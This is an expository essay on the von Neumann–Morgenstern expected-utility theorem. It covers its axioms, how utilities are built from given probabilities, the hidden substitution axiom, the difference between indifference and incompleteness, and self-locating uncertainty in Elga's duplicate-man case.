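# The probabilities assumed by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and what they mean for indifference and self-locating uncertainty

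## The theorem and the probabilities it takes as given

The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices fit together. It concerns an agent who compares risky options, such as a guaranteed dinner and a 60% chance of a concert. If the agent's preferences among such options meet four conditions, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern presented the theorem in the 1940s in the book that founded game theory.

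When von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, many economists doubted that utility could be a number. Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" held that choices reveal only an order. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. As Wolfgang Schwarz points out in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit that ranking no better than 100, 0 and −8. Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked whether this person would rather have a cup of coffee or a glass that a 50–50 chance device will fill with either tea or milk. Someone who prefers the coffee reveals that the step from milk up to coffee is bigger than the step from coffee up to tea. Preferences can therefore carry information about the distances between options as well as their order. But the 50% was already part of the question, and the person's answers about drinks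 don't explain where it came from.

### Lotteries and preferences

The theorem starts from a finite set of outcomes, say a concert, a dinner and nothing. A lottery is a probability distribution over them. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) writes the theorem out in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so it has to define a lottery exactly. Each outcome gets a non-negative number, and the numbers sum to one. For example, (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) is a lottery with a 20% chance of the concert, a 50% chance of dinner and a 30% chance of nothing. Dinner for certain is also a lottery, written (0, 1, 0).

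Two lotteries A and C combine into a mixture, pA + (1−p)C, which gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Formally, the mixture is just a weighted average of the two lotteries' probabilities, though one can picture it as a draw in two stages. For example, mixing (0.7, 0.3, 0) with weight 0.6 and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) with weight 0.4 gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), another ordinary lottery. Its first entry is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. Some presentations build all lotteries by mixing. *VNM Theorem*, an entry by abramdemski on the forum LessWrong, defines each outcome as a gamble and any probability distribution over finitely many gambles as another gamble.

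The agent ranks lotteries by weak preference ("at least as good as"), which also defines strict preference and indifference. She strictly prefers A to B when A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A. She is indifferent between them when each is at least as good as the other, meaning she ranks them exactly equal.

### The four axioms

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the first is at least as good as the second or the second is at least as good as the first.
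2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture pA + (1−p)C is better than B and some other mixture qA + (1−q)C is worse than B, with p and q both strictly between 0 and 1.
4. Independence: the agent prefers A to B exactly when she prefers pA + (1−p)C to pB + (1−p)C, for every lottery C and every p above 0.

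Completeness rules out incomparability, where the agent has no ranking of two options. How plausible that is depends on what a preference is. If a preference is just what the agent would choose, completeness is almost guaranteed, since she has to choose something. Completeness is more doubtful if a preference is a judgement about which option is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the hard case of comparing two more people in the world learning to read with two more people living to sixty. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent who violates it can lose money for nothing. She trades A for B and B for C, then pays to get A back.

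Continuity means that no outcome is so terrible that even the smallest chance of it spoils any gamble. Many people reject this when the outcome is their own death and the prize is ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, despite the small risk of being killed. This is a decent reply, but someone could still insist that crossing the road is a mistake people make without thinking.

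Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms. Under it, a part common to two lotteries, with the same probability in each, should make no difference to how they compare. The economist Maurice Allais found choices where it does seem to matter. Suppose one of 100 tickets is drawn. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever happens, and the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the sure $2,400. In the second choice, the 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, so one option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the other pays $2,500 on 33. Now many people choose the $2,500 option. Only the prize on the 66 tickets differs between the two choices, and within each choice that prize is the same for both options, so this pair of preferences violates independence. Decision theorists still argue about whether it is also irrational.

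Applied to indifference, independence becomes the rule of substitution. Replacing part of a mixture with something the agent ranks equal to that part doesn't change the mixture's rank. Li states this as a separate clause, alongside the one for strict preference.

The axioms contain probabilities but no utilities. The probabilities appear in the definition of a lottery and also in the continuity and independence axioms. Continuity is the claim that certain values of p exist, and independence is a claim about every p above 0. In Li's Lean code, a mixture is well-formed only if it comes with a proof that its weight lies between 0 and 1. The original axioms also rely on probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern listed no separate axiom of independence, but they postulated an operation that combines two utilities u and v into αu + (1−α)v, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that they interpreted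 as a probability.

The theorem also assumes that the numbers in a lottery multiply the way probabilities do, so a 50% chance of a 60% chance of the concert has to count as the same thing as a 30% chance of the concert. Schwarz lists this as a fifth axiom, the reduction of compound lotteries. Li's version needs no such axiom, because mixing two lists of numbers produces a third list, with no record of how many stages it took. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did postulate it, and they noticed that of all their axioms it comes closest to excluding a "utility of gambling", a pleasure or displeasure in taking chances. A person who enjoys the suspense of two draws would not treat them as equivalent to a single draw with the same overall odds.

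### What the theorem states

An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that she ranks lottery A at least as high as lottery B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). EU(L) is the sum of p(x) × u(x) over all outcomes x, where p(x) is the probability of x under L.

The function u is unique up to positive affine transformation. If u represents the agent's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. 10°C is 50°F and 20°C is 68°F, so whether one temperature is twice another depends on the scale, but the larger of two temperature differences is the same on both scales.

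Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". The theorem shows that such a thing, u, exists for agents who obey the axioms. It need not be a measure of happiness.

### Building a utility scale

The construction is easiest to follow with the concert and the dinner. Suppose the agent likes the concert best, then dinner, then nothing.

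We set u(concert) = 1 and u(nothing) = 0 by convention, much as a temperature scale assigns numbers to the freezing and boiling points of water. We then offer the agent a choice between dinner for certain and a gamble that gives her the concert with probability p and nothing otherwise. She takes dinner when p is very low and the gamble when p is very high. If she is indifferent at p = 0.6, the gamble's expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so u(dinner) must also be 0.6.

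The axioms guarantee that this turning point exists. By independence, the agent always prefers a greater chance of the concert, so the chances they prefer to dinner all lie above the ones they do not. Call the boundary p\*. If the agent preferred a p\* chance of the concert to dinner, then by continuity they would still prefer it after mixing in a small extra chance of nothing. But that mixture is a slightly lower chance of the concert, and the agent does not prefer any chance below p\* to dinner. The same argument in reverse shows that the agent cannot prefer dinner to a p\* chance of the concert either. By completeness, the agent must be indifferent between the two.

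Once we know that dinner has utility 0.6, we can predict a choice the agent has never faced. Suppose she must choose between a 50% chance of dinner and a 35% chance of the concert, and gets nothing if she loses. The first has expected utility 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and the second 0.35 × 1 = 0.35, so she prefers the chance of the concert.

The axioms give the same answer without using utilities. She ranks dinner equal to a 60% chance of the concert, so by substitution she ranks a 50% chance of dinner equal to a 50% chance of a 60% chance of the concert. By reduction, that is a 30% chance of the concert, which is worse than a 35% chance. The option's expected utility of 0.30 is therefore the probability of the concert that she ranks equal to the option, and dinner's utility of 0.6 is a probability of the same kind. With the ends of the scale set at 0 and 1, every utility between them is such a probability,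 so any doubt about what the probabilities mean is also a doubt about the utilities.

If an outcome is better than the concert or worse than nothing, it goes in the gamble, and the concert or nothing becomes the certain option. If the agent is indifferent between the concert for certain and a 50% chance of a festival and otherwise nothing, then 0.5 × u(festival) = 1, so u(festival) = 2. If she is indifferent between nothing for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of the concert and a 25% chance of a root canal, then 0.75 + 0.25 × u(root canal) = 0, so u(root canal) = −3.

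The example also shows why only affine changes of scale are sure to preserve the agent's preferences between gambles. Multiplying every utility by 10 and adding 5 makes the concert worth 15, dinner 11 and nothing 5. The 50% chance of dinner now scores 8 and the 35% chance of the concert 8.5, so the concert gamble still ranks higher. Raising dinner from 0.6 to 0.8 on the original scale keeps the three outcomes in the same order, but a 50% chance of dinner then scores 0.40 and beats the concert gamble. An ordinalist would see no difference between 0.6 and 0.8, but the agent's answer about the 60% chance distinguishes them.

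### Where p comes from

Suppose that the agent's gamble depends on a ball drawn from an urn, and she gets the concert if the ball is red and nothing otherwise. She says she is indifferent between this gamble and dinner. If she maximises expected utility, then u(dinner) = P(red) × 1. Someone who knows that 60 of the 100 balls are red can fill in P(red) and work out the utility of dinner, but someone who knows nothing about the urn learns only that the two unknowns are equal. Constructing u therefore requires already knowing p, so the construction can't be used to discover p.

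Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had assumed only that "imagined events can be combined with probabilities", and they chose to read those probabilities as long-run frequencies. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the probability distribution in their theory as "objectively given". But the proof does not depend on that reading. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* observes, nothing in the formalism forces a choice between objective chances, an agent's own degrees of belief, and the degrees of belief that her evidence supports. Li's code shows this clearly. It defines a lottery using only non-negative numbers that sum to one, without mentioning coins, frequencies or beliefs, and a proof checker would reject any proof that relied on an unstated assumption.

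The numbers need not be probabilities in any sense. Let (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) stand for the shares of an evening that someone spends at a concert, at dinner and doing nothing. The two conditions hold, so the theorem covers preferences among evenings, provided that those preferences obey the axioms. They probably will not, because half an evening at a concert and half at dinner may well be better than a whole evening of either, and independence forbids that preference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed that the events in one of their combinations exclude each other, so one cannot complement the other in this way. The proof therefore does not depend on what p stands for, but whether anyone should accept the axioms depends on it a great deal.

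Whose probabilities are used also matters for measuring utility. If the organisers of the gamble advertise a 60% chance of the concert but the agent privately believes it is 80%, her indifference between dinner and the gamble gives dinner a utility of 0.6 by their number and 0.8 by hers. Schwarz therefore adds the Probability Coordination Principle, which requires the agent's degrees of belief to match the objective probabilities of the lotteries on offer.

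Outside casinos, people often have to choose without being given probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit in doubtful weather. She may have good statistics for the region, but she still has to judge whether they apply to this mountain today. Economists call her problem "choice under uncertainty" and reserve "choice under risk" for options whose probabilities are given. The VNM theorem deals with choice under risk, so it can help the mountaineer only after she has settled on a probability.

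Deriving p takes a different kind of theorem. The agent ranks acts whose results depend on events, such as whether it snows, and the events are not assigned probabilities in advance. The best-known theorem of this kind is Leonard Savage's, from 1954, which obtains the probabilities from the agent's preferences between bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* distinguishes theorems in which a utility function alone represents preferences over lotteries from theorems in which a utility function and a probability function together represent preferences over acts.

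### Two meanings of "indifference", and a man who may be a copy

So far, "indifference" has described preferences. Many texts also use the word for a rule about belief, the "principle of indifference", which assigns equal probability to possibilities that are alike in the relevant ways. A better name is the "equal-credence principle", where "credence" is philosophers' term for degree of belief.

Indifference and equal probability can occur separately. The agent above is indifferent between dinner and a 60% chance of the concert, though no two possibilities in her story have equal probability. Someone who gives heads and tails equal credence will still care how the coin lands if heads wins a concert ticket and tails wins nothing. If, however, she does not care whether she wins the ticket on heads or on tails, that suggests she finds the two equally likely. This inference assumes that the ticket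 is worth the same to her however the coin lands, which the VNM axioms do not guarantee.

The confusion does the most harm with a kind of uncertainty that lotteries were not designed for. The philosopher Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* describes a man named Al who goes to sleep knowing that researchers will make a duplicate of him in a duplicate room during the night. In the morning, both men will wake up with the same apparent memories, and everything will feel the same to each of them. When Al wakes up, he knows everything relevant about the world, including that one of the two men is the original, but he doesn't know whether he is that man.

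This is self-locating uncertainty, which is uncertainty about who, where or when one is. Al could know every fact about what the world is like and still not know which person in it he is. Philosophers describe this uncertainty using centred worlds, each of which is a possible world together with a marked person and a marked time. Al is unsure which of two centred worlds is his. The two share the same possible world and differ only in which person is marked.

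Elga argues that Al should give each of them credence one half. The general rule, which Elga calls INDIFFERENCE, is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence", where centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and are indistinguishable from the inside. The rule has nothing to do with what Al wants.

Suppose the researchers offer whoever wakes up a choice between dinner and a sealed envelope. The envelope holds a concert ticket if he is the original and nothing if he is the duplicate. If Al shares the tastes of the agent above, and if Elga's one half can serve as the p in a mixture, then the envelope is worth 0.5 to him and he should take the dinner, which is worth 0.6. The second condition is the difficult one because the axioms contain no test for whether the envelope counts as a lottery. If it does, the theorem applies to Al's choice.

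## How the given probabilities shape the meaning of indifference

Suppose that Al's envelope does count as a lottery, with probability one half on the concert ticket and one half on nothing. It is then the same lottery as a fair coin toss that gives him the ticket on heads and nothing on tails. Al must be indifferent between the two, because the theorem represents both by the same list of probabilities and a lottery cannot be preferred to itself. This follows from the definition of a lottery, before any axiom is applied. Al may feel that betting on a coin toss is very different from betting on which man he is, but the framework cannot represent that feeling.

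### A coin and a die

The same thing happens with ordinary gambles. One gamble might give an agent the concert ticket if a coin lands heads, and another might give it if a die lands on an even number. Each gamble assigns probabilities (0.5, 0, 0.5) to concert, dinner and nothing. When we treat the gambles as lotteries, we keep only these probabilities and ignore whether they came from the coin or the die.

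Some writers state this step explicitly. *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) starts from acts whose results depend on an unknown state of nature, and lists as a "natural assumption" that two acts are equivalent if they induce the same lottery. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, make it a formal condition that the agent is indifferent between two gambles if they generate the same lottery. Stated this way, the step is a claim about preferences that someone's preferences might not satisfy.

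Suppose the concert is outdoors and the chance of rain is 50%. An agent may well prefer a ticket she wins if a coin lands heads to a ticket she wins if it rains, since with the second she can only win a concert in the rain. The usual repair is to treat a wet concert and a dry one as different outcomes. The two gambles then have different distributions, and she can rank them as she likes. But if "a concert won with a coin" may also count as a different outcome from "a concert won with a die", then gambles on different devices never share a distribution and the indifference condition no longer constrains anybody. The axioms don't determine which differences between outcomes are worth caring about, so someone has to decide that separately.

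The condition also contributes more to expected utility than one might guess. Fishburn and Wakker show this starting from Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a preference between two gambles does not depend on what they pay in events where both pay the same. Take a wheel with a red, a green and a blue sector, and write (x, y, z) for the gamble that pays x on red, y on green and z on blue. Given standard conditions on ordering and continuity, an agent who obeys the principle ranks gambles by a sum R(x) + G(y) + B(z). Each colour has its own scale, so money might matter a great deal to her on red and hardly at all on blue. The sum does not separate how likely red is from how much she cares about prizes that come with red.

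Now add that the sectors are equally probable and that only the distribution matters. The gambles (x, y, z) and (y, x, z) are then the same lottery, so the agent must be indifferent between them:

R(x) + G(y) = R(y) + G(x), and therefore R(x) − R(y) = G(x) − G(y).

Moving from prize y to prize x is worth as much on red as on green or blue, whatever the two prizes are, so the three scales differ only by constants. We can replace them with one utility function u, equal to three times any of them, and rank gambles by their expected utility, u(x)/3 + u(y)/3 + u(z)/3. The sure-thing principle alone does not imply this ranking. We also had to assume indifference between gambles that only swap prizes between colors, an assumption that looks like a mere matter of notation.

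### One stage or two

The reduction of compound lotteries also counts two gambles as one. *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* treats it as an assumption about preference, namely that the agent is indifferent between a lottery over lotteries and the one-stage lottery with the same overall odds. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead wrote it as an equation, which makes the two lotteries the same object, so the question of indifference between them doesn't arise.

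How much reduction does the theorem need? Mongin (2001), in *A note on mixture sets in decision theory*, worked this out using an abstract version of mixing that the mathematicians Herstein and Milnor introduced in 1953. A "mixture set" is any collection of things with an operation that combines two of them with a weight. The operation has to obey three rules:

1. Mixing x and y with all the weight on x gives x.
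2. The order in which we name x and y makes no difference.
3. Mixing x with y, and then mixing the result with more y, is the same as mixing once with the product of the two weights on x.

Suppose a gamble gives $1 with probability 1/4, and otherwise leads to a second gamble that gives $1 with probability 1/3 and $2 with probability 2/3. The rules reduce this to an even chance of $1 or $2, because 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. But they do not reduce everything. Consider these two gambles:

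- a 1/4 chance of $3, and otherwise a gamble with a 1/3 chance of $1 and a 2/3 chance of $2
- a 1/4 chance of $1, and otherwise a gamble with a 1/3 chance of $3 and a 2/3 chance of $2

Each lottery gives a 25% chance of $1, a 50% chance of $2 and a 25% chance of $3, but under the three rules they count as different objects. Herstein and Milnor's version of the VNM theorem still applies, so the theorem does not need the full principle of reduction.

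The agent ends up indifferent between these two gambles anyway. The theorem gives her a utility function under which a mixture's utility is the weighted average of its parts' utilities, and both gambles come to u($1)/4 + u($2)/2 + u($3)/4. In this setting the indifference follows from the axioms, so someone who dislikes it can dispute one of them. Mongin nevertheless saw little gain in the weaker framework, which cannot express a single draw with three different prizes, and recommended assuming full reduction.

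Another of Mongin's constructions shows how much the choice of which gambles count as equal can constrain preferences. It has three elements, x, y and z. Any mixture of x and y is y, any mixture of y and z is z, and any mixture of z and x is x. The construction satisfies all three rules. If an agent prefers x to y, then by independence she prefers an even mixture of x and y to an even mixture of y and y. But both mixtures are y, so she would have to prefer y to itself, which is impossible. The same argument rules out preferring y to x, and it applies to the other pairs too. By completeness, she must then be indifferent among all three, whatever her tastes. Nobody mixes gambles this way, but the probability calculus also equates some gambles with others, and an agent who accepts it accepts the indifferences that follow.

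### What people do with equal odds

Experiments can test whether people have these indifferences. In *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti asked people to bet on the colour of a card. In one bet, the card came from a deck that was half red and half black. In another, it came from one of two equally likely decks, one 25% red and the other 75% red. In a third, the two equally likely decks were all red and all black. The chance of winning is one half in each bet, so under the VNM theorem all three are the same lottery. The subjects were 84 actuaries recruited at a professional congress in Berlin and 125 students at Bocconi University in Italy.

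This study follows a 2007 experiment in which Yoram Halevy found that students' attitudes to two-stage bets closely matched their attitudes to Daniel Ellsberg's bet on an urn of unknown composition. Halevy suggested that a failure to reduce compound lotteries lay behind both. Other researchers got similar results with more students and with a representative sample of Americans. Aydogan and colleagues found that this strong relationship did not carry over to people with more training. In their version of Ellsberg's bet, which used a deck of cards with an unknown mix of colours, attitudes to complexity explained part of the reaction among students but not among actuaries. In both groups, the reaction came mainly from how people treat unknown probabilities.

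Armantier and Treich (2016), in *The Rich Domain of Risk*, found another problem besides two-stage draws. They gave subjects bets with objective probabilities, and the subjects behaved systematically differently when the winning event was complex than when it was simple. People therefore do not seem to treat all risk alike, even when they could work out the odds.

So the rule that equal odds mean equal rank describes many people poorly, but it could still be a good rule. If someone ranks the two-deck bet below the plain one because she got the arithmetic wrong, she will presumably change her mind once she sees that both offer 50%. The role of complexity among the students fits this reading, though the actuaries were also about twice their age and had much more education, so the comparison cannot isolate skill with probabilities. A harder case is someone who knows that the odds are equal and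 still prefers her uncertainty in a single stage. Calling her irrational requires an argument about what is worth caring about, and the VNM theorem can't supply it because it assumes that argument's conclusion.

### The independence axiom inside the word "utility"

For several years, people were puzzled that von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list independence among their axioms, because expected utility requires it. Their proof was correct, so they must have assumed independence without listing it.

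Fishburn and Wakker explain that a utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's book corresponds to an indifference class, the set of all lotteries that the agent ranks equal to a given one, and is not yet a number. Von Neumann and Morgenstern observed that people can combine events with probabilities, and added that "therefore the same must be assumed for the utilities attached to them". They thus extended the mixing operation from lotteries to classes. If [P] and [Q] are the classes that contain the lotteries P and Q, they assumed that p[P] + (1−p)[Q] is the class that contains pP + (1−p)Q.

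To mix two classes, we take a lottery from each, mix the lotteries, and find the class of the result. The mixture of the classes is well defined only if that class is the same whichever lotteries we pick. The substitution rule guarantees this, because it lets us swap P for any other member of [P].

An agent who dislikes spread shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose she values a money gamble at its mean minus half its standard deviation, which measures how far the results typically lie from the mean. A 50–50 gamble on $0 or $100 has a mean of $50 and a standard deviation of $50, so its value is $50 − $25 = $25. She is therefore indifferent between this gamble and $25 for sure, which puts the two in the same indifference class.

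Now mix each of them half-and-half with $25:

| | The gamble, mixed with $25 | $25 for sure, mixed with $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 25% chance of $0, 25% chance of $100, 50% chance of $25 | $25 for sure |
| Mean | 37.5 | 25 |
| Standard deviation | 37.5 | 0 |
| Value | 18.75 | 25 |

Both columns mix the class worth 25 with itself, using the same weights, yet one result is 18.75 and the other is 25. The phrase "half of this utility and half of that one" therefore has no meaning for this agent, and using it assumes that no agent has preferences like hers.

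Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared their operation to the addition of masses. If we join object A to object B, the mass of the whole is the sum of the two masses, and swapping A for another object of equal mass changes nothing. This is a fact about the physical world that people had to discover, and it doesn't hold for every quantity. Mongin cites an example from Gudder and Schroeck in which blending two different gasolines, both with an octane number of 100, produces a gasoline with an octane number of 105. The octane number of a blend depends on which fuels are used, not just on their octane numbers. Similarly, when the agent who dislikes spread blends two prospects worth 25, she gets one worth 18.75. Fishburn and Wakker add that substitution for lotteries lacks the empirical support that the rule for masses has, as research on risky choice has amply shown.

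We might hope that the conditions von Neumann and Morgenstern did write down are enough if we read them as conditions on lotteries. One is that if v is better than u, a mixture of the two is better than u and worse than v. The agent who dislikes spread breaks this rule too. She prefers the 50–50 gamble to $24 for sure, but values an even mixture of the two less than either. Her preferences are also rather hard to defend, because she values a 10% chance of $100 at 10 − 15 = −5 and so would rather have nothing than that chance.

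An agent can, however, violate substitution while satisfying everything in their list. Let c be the chance of the concert and d the chance of dinner, and suppose an agent ranks lotteries by (c + d)/(1 + d). This is a weighted average of 1 for the concert, ½ for dinner and 0 for nothing, in which dinner counts double. She always likes a better prize more, and she ranks every mixture of two unequal lotteries between them. Dinner for certain scores ½, and so does a 50% chance of the concert. But half a chance of dinner scores 0.5/1.5, or one third, while half of a 50% chance of the concert scores one quarter. She is indifferent between dinner and a 50% chance of the concert, yet prefers a half chance of the first to a half chance of the second, so no utility function can represent her as maximising expected utility. Fishburn and Wakker mention theories of this general kind, which Chew and Fishburn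 developed in 1983 as alternatives to expected utility.

### How people found it

Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first statements of independence for lotteries, in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*. Neither claimed the idea as new or credited anyone else for it, which suggests it was already common knowledge in their circle. The economist Kenneth Arrow later remembered learning it from conversations in the corridors of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

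Fishburn and Wakker think Norman Dalkey may have been the first to see where von Neumann and Morgenstern had put the axiom. In a 1949 RAND memorandum, *A numerical scale for partially ordered utilities*, Dalkey proposed reading their utilities as indifference classes and pointed out that this reading "would require further axiomatization". It needs substitution, the axiom that if A and B have the same utility, then so do the mixture of A with C and the mixture of B with C in the same proportions. The memorandum went largely unnoticed, and the French economist Edmond Malinvaud was the first to publish the point, in 1952.

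Meanwhile, others had been arguing about whether the axiom was necessary. In 1948 Savage and Milton Friedman claimed that a weaker rule would do, roughly that a mixture ranks between its parts. In 1950 Paul Samuelson convinced Savage that this was not enough, and Savage convinced Samuelson that rational people should accept the full axiom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not add it to their list, and wrote in the preface to their 1953 edition that their discussion of "natural operations" already covered what mattered in it. This is fair mathematically, but as Fishburn and Wakker say, indifference classes were an unfortunate place to start, because people choose between lotteries, not between indifference classes.

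The phrase "mutually exclusive", which von Neumann and Morgenstern had used for the same purpose, finally persuaded Samuelson. The prizes in a mixture cannot complement each other as a left and a right shoe do, because the agent never gets both. This is a good reason to expect less interaction between prizes in a lottery than between goods consumed together, but it does not address the objection of the agent who dislikes spread. She already knows that she will get only one prize. She objects to the spread of the whole lottery, which is the same whether or not she could have complementary uses for the prizes.

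### Indifference and having no ranking

If an agent's preferences are complete, she prefers neither of two options exactly when she ranks them equal. Without completeness, she may also prefer neither because she has no ranking of them at all.

In *Representation of strongly independent preorders by sets of scalar-valued functions*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) study agents who keep independence but give up completeness, an axiom that von Neumann and Morgenstern called "very dubious". Such an agent can have a set of utility functions instead of just one. She ranks A at least as high as B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as much expected utility as B.

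An agent might be torn between two ways of valuing dinner. On both scales, a concert is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0, but dinner is worth 0.6 on one scale and 0.4 on the other. If she can have either dinner or a 50% chance of the concert, dinner is better on the first scale and the gamble is better on the second, so she has no ranking of the two. The same is true if the chance is 55%. Yet she prefers a 55% chance of the concert to a 50% chance, since it is better on both scales.

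If "prefers neither" meant "ranks equal", then dinner would be equal to both the 50% chance and the 55% chance. By transitivity the two chances would be equal, but they are not. The usual method of measuring utility also fails here, because it requires a single probability at which the agent switches from dinner to the gamble, and she prefers neither between 40% and 60%.

The standard way to tell the two conditions apart is to improve one option slightly. If an agent is indifferent between dinner and a 60% chance of the concert, she will take the gamble when the chance rises to 60.1%. More generally, if she ranks A equal to B and prefers C to A, then by independence she prefers pC + (1−p)A to A for every p above 0, however small, and by transitivity she prefers it to B as well. The agent with two scales, by contrast, still had no preference after the chance rose by five percentage points.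 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's hard case compares two more people who learn to read with two more who live to sixty. Few people who found that comparison hard would find it easy if one of the new readers also got a free pencil, so it is probably the same kind of case as hers.

We can't tell from a single choice whether an agent is indifferent or has no ranking, because the agent has to take something in both cases. Al might shrug and take the envelope over the coin toss for either reason. We learn more by adding a dollar to the coin toss and asking again. If he likes dollars but shrugs again, he was not indifferent, and we can't use his first answer to work out what probability he gives to being the original.

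The test is less conclusive in the other direction, because one successful improvement may only show that the improvement was large. The agent with two scales, for example, would have had a preference if we had raised the chance of the concert from 50% to 65%. To rule this out, we can use continuity. McCarthy and colleagues use a version from the mathematician Robert Aumann, which says that if mixing y with x makes it better than z no matter how small the chance of x, then y was already at least as good as z. So if every slight improvement to dinner makes it better than the gamble, dinner is at least as good as the gamble. If every slight improvement to the gamble also makes it better than dinner, the gamble is at least as good as dinner, and we can infer indifference from strict preferences alone.

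"However small" requires an endless supply of smaller and smaller improvements. The given probabilities again make this possible, because a lottery can always offer half the chance it offered before, while an improvement in money can't be smaller than one cent.

Assigning numbers can hide the difference between being indifferent between two options and having no ranking of them. Dalkey's memorandum extended the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale to many agents with incomplete rankings, in a way that could turn a partial order into a complete one. For the agent with two scales, averaging them gives dinner a utility of 0.5. This respects all her strict preferences, but it also gives dinner the same score as a 50% chance of the concert, and she does not rank those two equal. If one option scores lower than another, we can infer that she does not prefer it, but we cannot infer from a tie that she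 is indifferent.

### How much one tie reveals

*Independence and indifferent points imply continuity* (Bauch, 2025) proves that if an agent's preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, enough ties between different lotteries make the continuity axiom unnecessary. With three prizes, one such tie is enough.

We can see why by drawing all the lotteries over three prizes as a triangle, with a guaranteed prize at each corner. Suppose the agent ranks two points equal. By independence, she also ranks all the points on the straight line through them within the triangle equal. Independence implies the same for every parallel line, so one tie fills the whole triangle with lines of indifference. Unless she is indifferent to everything, her preference rises steadily as we cross these lines in one direction, without a sudden jump.

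For example, if someone is indifferent between dinner and a 60% chance of the concert, the parallel line through a 50% chance of dinner also passes through a 30% chance of the concert. This matches the earlier result from substitution and reduction.

A person might refuse to accept any risk of death for ten dollars. She compares lotteries by their chance of death, and considers the chance of winning the money only if the chances of death are equal. Her preferences satisfy independence but violate continuity. If the only possible outcomes are death, nothing and ten dollars, two lotteries with the same chance of death and the same chance of winning the money are the same lottery, so she is never indifferent between different lotteries. If she were indifferent between even one pair of different lotteries, she would have to accept some small risk of death for the money or not care about the money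 at all.

With more prizes, one tie is not enough to guarantee continuity. If we add five dollars to the list, she can be indifferent between five dollars for certain and a 60% chance of ten while still refusing every risk of death. Bauch's general condition requires one fewer tied lottery than there are prizes, and the tied lotteries must be spread out enough to span a hyperplane, which is a line in the triangle and a plane when there are four prizes. The result also depends on independence. Bauch describes an agent who is indifferent among all lotteries with exactly a 50% chance of the first prize and orders the rest by strict priorities like those above. This agent has many ties but still violates continuity.

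The result also holds in reverse, since every expected-utility maximiser has ties of this kind. With three or more prizes, an agent who is never indifferent between different lotteries cannot be maximising expected utility. The agent with two scales for dinner is an example. Two lotteries tie for her only if they are equal on both scales, which happens only when they are identical. Her preferences satisfy Aumann's continuity condition but are incomplete, so Bauch's theorem does not apply to her. Recording her missing rankings as ties would make dinner equal to both a 50% and a 55% chance of the concert, and no set of parallel lines can fit both ties.

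## Probabilities as frequencies or chances in the world

To find out what dinner is worth to an agent, we need a probability that does not depend on her opinions. This is the best reason for reading p as a fact about the world, and the one von Neumann and Morgenstern gave. They wanted to use probability to construct an individual's utility scale, and they wrote that the common view of probability as a subjective estimate "would not serve our purpose". They thought the simplest procedure was to insist on "probability as frequency in long runs".

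Suppose the gamble depends on a roulette wheel. Two experimenters who each spin it ten thousand times will find nearly the same frequency of red, whatever the agent believes about it. If they then ask her at what frequency she is indifferent between the gamble and dinner, they will agree on her utility for dinner. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted this kind of agreement, and stressed that an experimenter should be able to obtain a person's preferences "in a reproducible way" just by asking.

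Von Neumann and Morgenstern say in a footnote that if someone objects to the frequency interpretation, probability and preference "can be axiomatized together", and they promise to discuss this on another occasion. Savage's theorem does roughly what the footnote describes.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also did not think that every uncertainty can be described by a frequency. Their Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, can treat the weather statistically and calculate the expected harvest. Someone who trades with other people cannot treat their decisions this way, because they are also reasoning about him. Von Neumann and Morgenstern developed game theory for that case.

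### Preferences over endless sequences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern insisted on interpreting probabilities as frequencies, but their axioms don't include frequencies. *Expected utility theory from the frequentist perspective* (Hu, 2009) adds them, partly to support theories of players who learn about a game from experience.

Hu replaces each lottery with an infinite sequence of outcomes in which the proportion of each outcome approaches a limit. If the sequence alternates forever between "concert" and "nothing", both limits are one half. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who founded the modern frequentist theory, called such a sequence a collective if it was also random, with no pattern that a finite rule could generate, but he never managed to define this randomness rigorously. Hu's main results hold with or without randomness, so the alternating sequence is allowed.

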